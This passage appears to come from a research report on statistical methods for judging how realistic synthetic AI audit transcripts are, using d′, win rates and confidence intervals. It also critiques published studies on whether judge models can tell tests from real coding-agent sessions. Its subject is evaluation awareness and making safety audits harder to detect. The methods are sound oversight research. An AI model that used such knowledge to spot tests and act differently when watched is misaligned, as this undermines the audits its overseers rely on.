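| Matching and truncation | Similar tasks, and both transcripts in a pair cut to the same number of turns |
| Order | Every pair in both orders, with pass rates of 42.0% (synthetic second) and 24.0% (synthetic first) |
| Ties and missing answers | Ties not allowed, 40 of 2,500 answers missing, possible range 32.5% to 34.1% |
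| Controls | Crude fakes pass in 2% of pairs, and 20 further real sessions win 47% |
| Selection | Nobody used this judge to choose or revise the audits |
| Balanced pass rate | 33.0% (95% interval 24% to 43%) |
| Sensitivity and bias | d′ = 0.64 (0.27 to 1.00), k = 0.36 |
| Pass rate without position bias | 32.5% (24% to 42%) |

The judge's version matters because companies update and withdraw models, sometimes during a study. Souly and colleagues had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because the preview version was no longer available, and they disclosed the substitution.

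Researchers can use the same name for a metric even when they prompt the judge with different questions. Kissane and colleagues told the judge that the synthetic transcript came from an evaluation of the assistant's behaviour. Menon removed that description and asked only which transcript was synthetic, partly to get closer to spontaneous evaluation awareness. Both called the result a realism win rate.

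The transcript format is worth reporting along with the judge's prompt because it can change the win rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the judge each transcript as structured data and tried putting the conversation before or after the system prompt and tool definitions. This changed the absolute win rates, especially for Opus 4.7. DISH, their method of running audits inside a real coding agent, still did better than ordinary Petri. They also removed the material that DISH had added and judged the transcripts again. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the win rate fell roughly to the level of ordinary audits, so its gain had come from the added material rather than a more convincing conversation.

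The reasoning setting can affect both sensitivity and position bias, so a reader needs it to repeat the test.

A report should describe where the reference set came from and how the researchers selected it. Ahlqvist and colleagues excluded sessions longer than 70,000 tokens because these would have overflowed one judge's context window. The exclusion was necessary, but it left the reference set without very long sessions, which are an important part of how people use coding agents. Cutting transcripts short can instead delete the evidence of a test, so Menon checked by hand that the cap on evaluation transcripts hadn't removed signs such as the shutdown alert.

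The crude fakes check the judge, and the extra real sessions give a baseline for the pass rate. Zhu similarly recommends reporting each reliability statistic next to the value that error-free verdicts would give. In Zhu's data, a common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so the value of about 0.52 reflected the set of answers being marked and was not evidence of a mediocre judge.

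If the judge did help to choose or revise the synthetic transcripts, a second judge should score the final set.

### Why percentage points mislead near zero

A gain of five percentage points can reflect a larger shift in evidence near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26% with critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues' method of revising each move in an audit. The same shift in evidence would raise a rate of 0.1% to only 0.7%.

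The table converts their published win rates to d′ with the formula d′ = √2 × z(1 − pass rate). The d′ values are not from their paper, and the conversion assumes that the judges have no position bias. The last column shows how much the fall in d′ could vary because the paper rounds the win rates to whole percentages.

| Target and judge | Pass rate | Rise in points | d′ | Fall in d′ | Range from rounding |
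|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | 5 | 3.29 to 2.20 | 1.09 | 0.81 to 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | 16 | 1.81 to 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | 5 | 2.90 to 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.63 to 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | 9 | 1.53 to 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.43 to 0.54 |

Sonnet 4.6 has by far the largest gain in percentage points, but GPT-5.5 has the largest fall in d′. Rounding alone makes the d′ ranking uncertain. A reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts GPT-5.5's starting d′ between 3.64 and 3.07. If the true rate was near 1.5%, GPT-5.5's d′ could have fallen less than Sonnet 4.6's.

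The paper gives more exact rates for a smaller set of scenarios and references. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 0.7% to 5.5% and Sonnet 4.6's from 8.9% to 27.8%, so d′ fell by 1.21 and 1.07. Rounding can't explain why GPT-5.5's fall is larger, but chance easily could. With 48 scenarios and 20 references, GPT-5.5 made about 960 comparisons, assuming one answer for each, so 0.7% is about seven wins. With ten wins, its fall would have been 1.01.

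The ranking also depends on the assumed shape of the evidence distributions. With logistic curves in place of normal ones, the natural measure of change is the log-odds of passing, which rise by 1.30 for Opus 4.8 and 1.15 for Sonnet 4.6. This puts Opus 4.8 ahead, reversing the table's ranking. There are few data far from 50% to show which curve is right.

It's best to report changes in both percentage points and d′, and to give rates below 10% to at least one decimal place. The change in percentage points shows how much more often the judge picks the synthetic audits as real, and the change in d′ shows how far the judge's evidence shifted. Neither scale makes the rows fully comparable, because each row has a different judge.

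If the pass rate is exactly zero, the log-linear correction gives a finite d′. Hautus found the correction nearly unbiased for observers with a neutral criterion and more than about 50 trials. But the corrected value depends on the number of trials, so converting the upper end of the Wilson interval to d′ is often more informative. For Menon's pilot, the upper end is 7.1%, which gives a d′ of at least 2.1 if the 50 comparisons were independent.

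### What a result allows an author to say

| Finding | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of 33% | This judge picked the synthetic transcript in 33% of pairs from these two sets | A third of the tests look real |
| Pass rate rises from 10% to 26% with the same judge and references | The revised tests beat real transcripts more often with this judge | The revised tests are 2.6 times as realistic |
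| Whole 90% interval for accuracy between 45% and 55%, controls passed | This judge was within 5 points of chance on these pairs | The tests are indistinguishable from real use |
| Pass rate near 50%, with the tested model as judge | When asked to compare transcripts, this model did about as well as a guesser | The model does not know it is being tested |
| Pass rate of 2%, with the tested model as judge | When asked, this model picked out the test in 98% of pairs | The model knew during the test that it was in one |

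The claim that a third of the tests look real would need support from the win rates of individual transcripts, because the average win rate would also be 33% if every test passed as real against a third of the references.

Calling synthetic items "indistinguishable from real use" means that no possible judge can tell them apart, so a single judge that does better than chance disproves it. An author can make a narrower claim by trying several strong judges, a trained classifier and ratings of single transcripts, then reporting the highest accuracy any of them reached. The reference set also has to represent real use, so it can't come from one person's coding sessions.

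A pass rate, high or low, is only indirect evidence of whether the tested model was aware of the test, so it cannot establish what the model knew. The judge has a second transcript for comparison and a hint that a test is involved, and the tested model has neither. The tested model may also react to cues that it would not use when asked to identify a test.

### How published studies compare

Souly and colleagues randomised the order, varied the prompt and stated clearly that all their real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but their summary is less careful. It describes accuracy on everyday tasks as "near-chance" for all models, although the best model was right 62% of the time, a d′ of 0.43. If the 62% came from 100 independent pairs, its Wilson interval would run from 52% to 71%. "All models" also leaves out GPT-5, one of the four models in the study, which they did not test on this, according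 to a note under the results. The summary's phrase "fail to reliably distinguish" is fair for a judge that is wrong 38% of the time.

Lim and Neo follow the list most closely on uncertainty and controls. They use the t-distribution to calculate their main interval from sessions instead of comparisons, and include a baseline of real sessions. They name the exact release of the judge and warn that it belongs to the same family as one of the targets.

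Their claim is stronger than their design supports. They write that a judge cannot reliably distinguish continued sessions from the originals, but the judge compared both kinds only with other real sessions, never a continued session with its own original. A direct comparison could well be easier, because the two transcripts share an opening and the judge could focus on where they differ. Their data support the narrower claim that the judge picked continued sessions over other real sessions about as often as it did the originals.

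Lim and Neo also report the difference separately for nine combinations of scenario and target. In one, the continued sessions won 5.5 points less often than the originals, with a standard error of 2.3, and they suggest that the shared model family might be part of the reason. That result has a p-value of about 0.04, but among nine independent comparisons with no real differences, at least one would look that extreme about 30% of the time. Holm's correction, which *evalci* includes, accounts for this by requiring a p-value below 0.006 for the most extreme of the nine.

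Ahlqvist and colleagues are the most thorough about the judge and the prompt. They print the prompt, vary the transcript format, swap judges on the coding audits and score selected audits on held-out references. Their claims mostly stay within the evidence. They write that refinement makes audits "harder to distinguish" from deployment and that a substantial gap remains, and they acknowledge that no human has validated the realism judgments. Their main results would be easier to reuse if they reported separate rates for the two orders and one more decimal place. They released the 20 WildChat conversations from their reference set, but the donors of the 20 Claude Code sessions allowed only internal use, so other researchers can repeat only half of the comparisons exactly.
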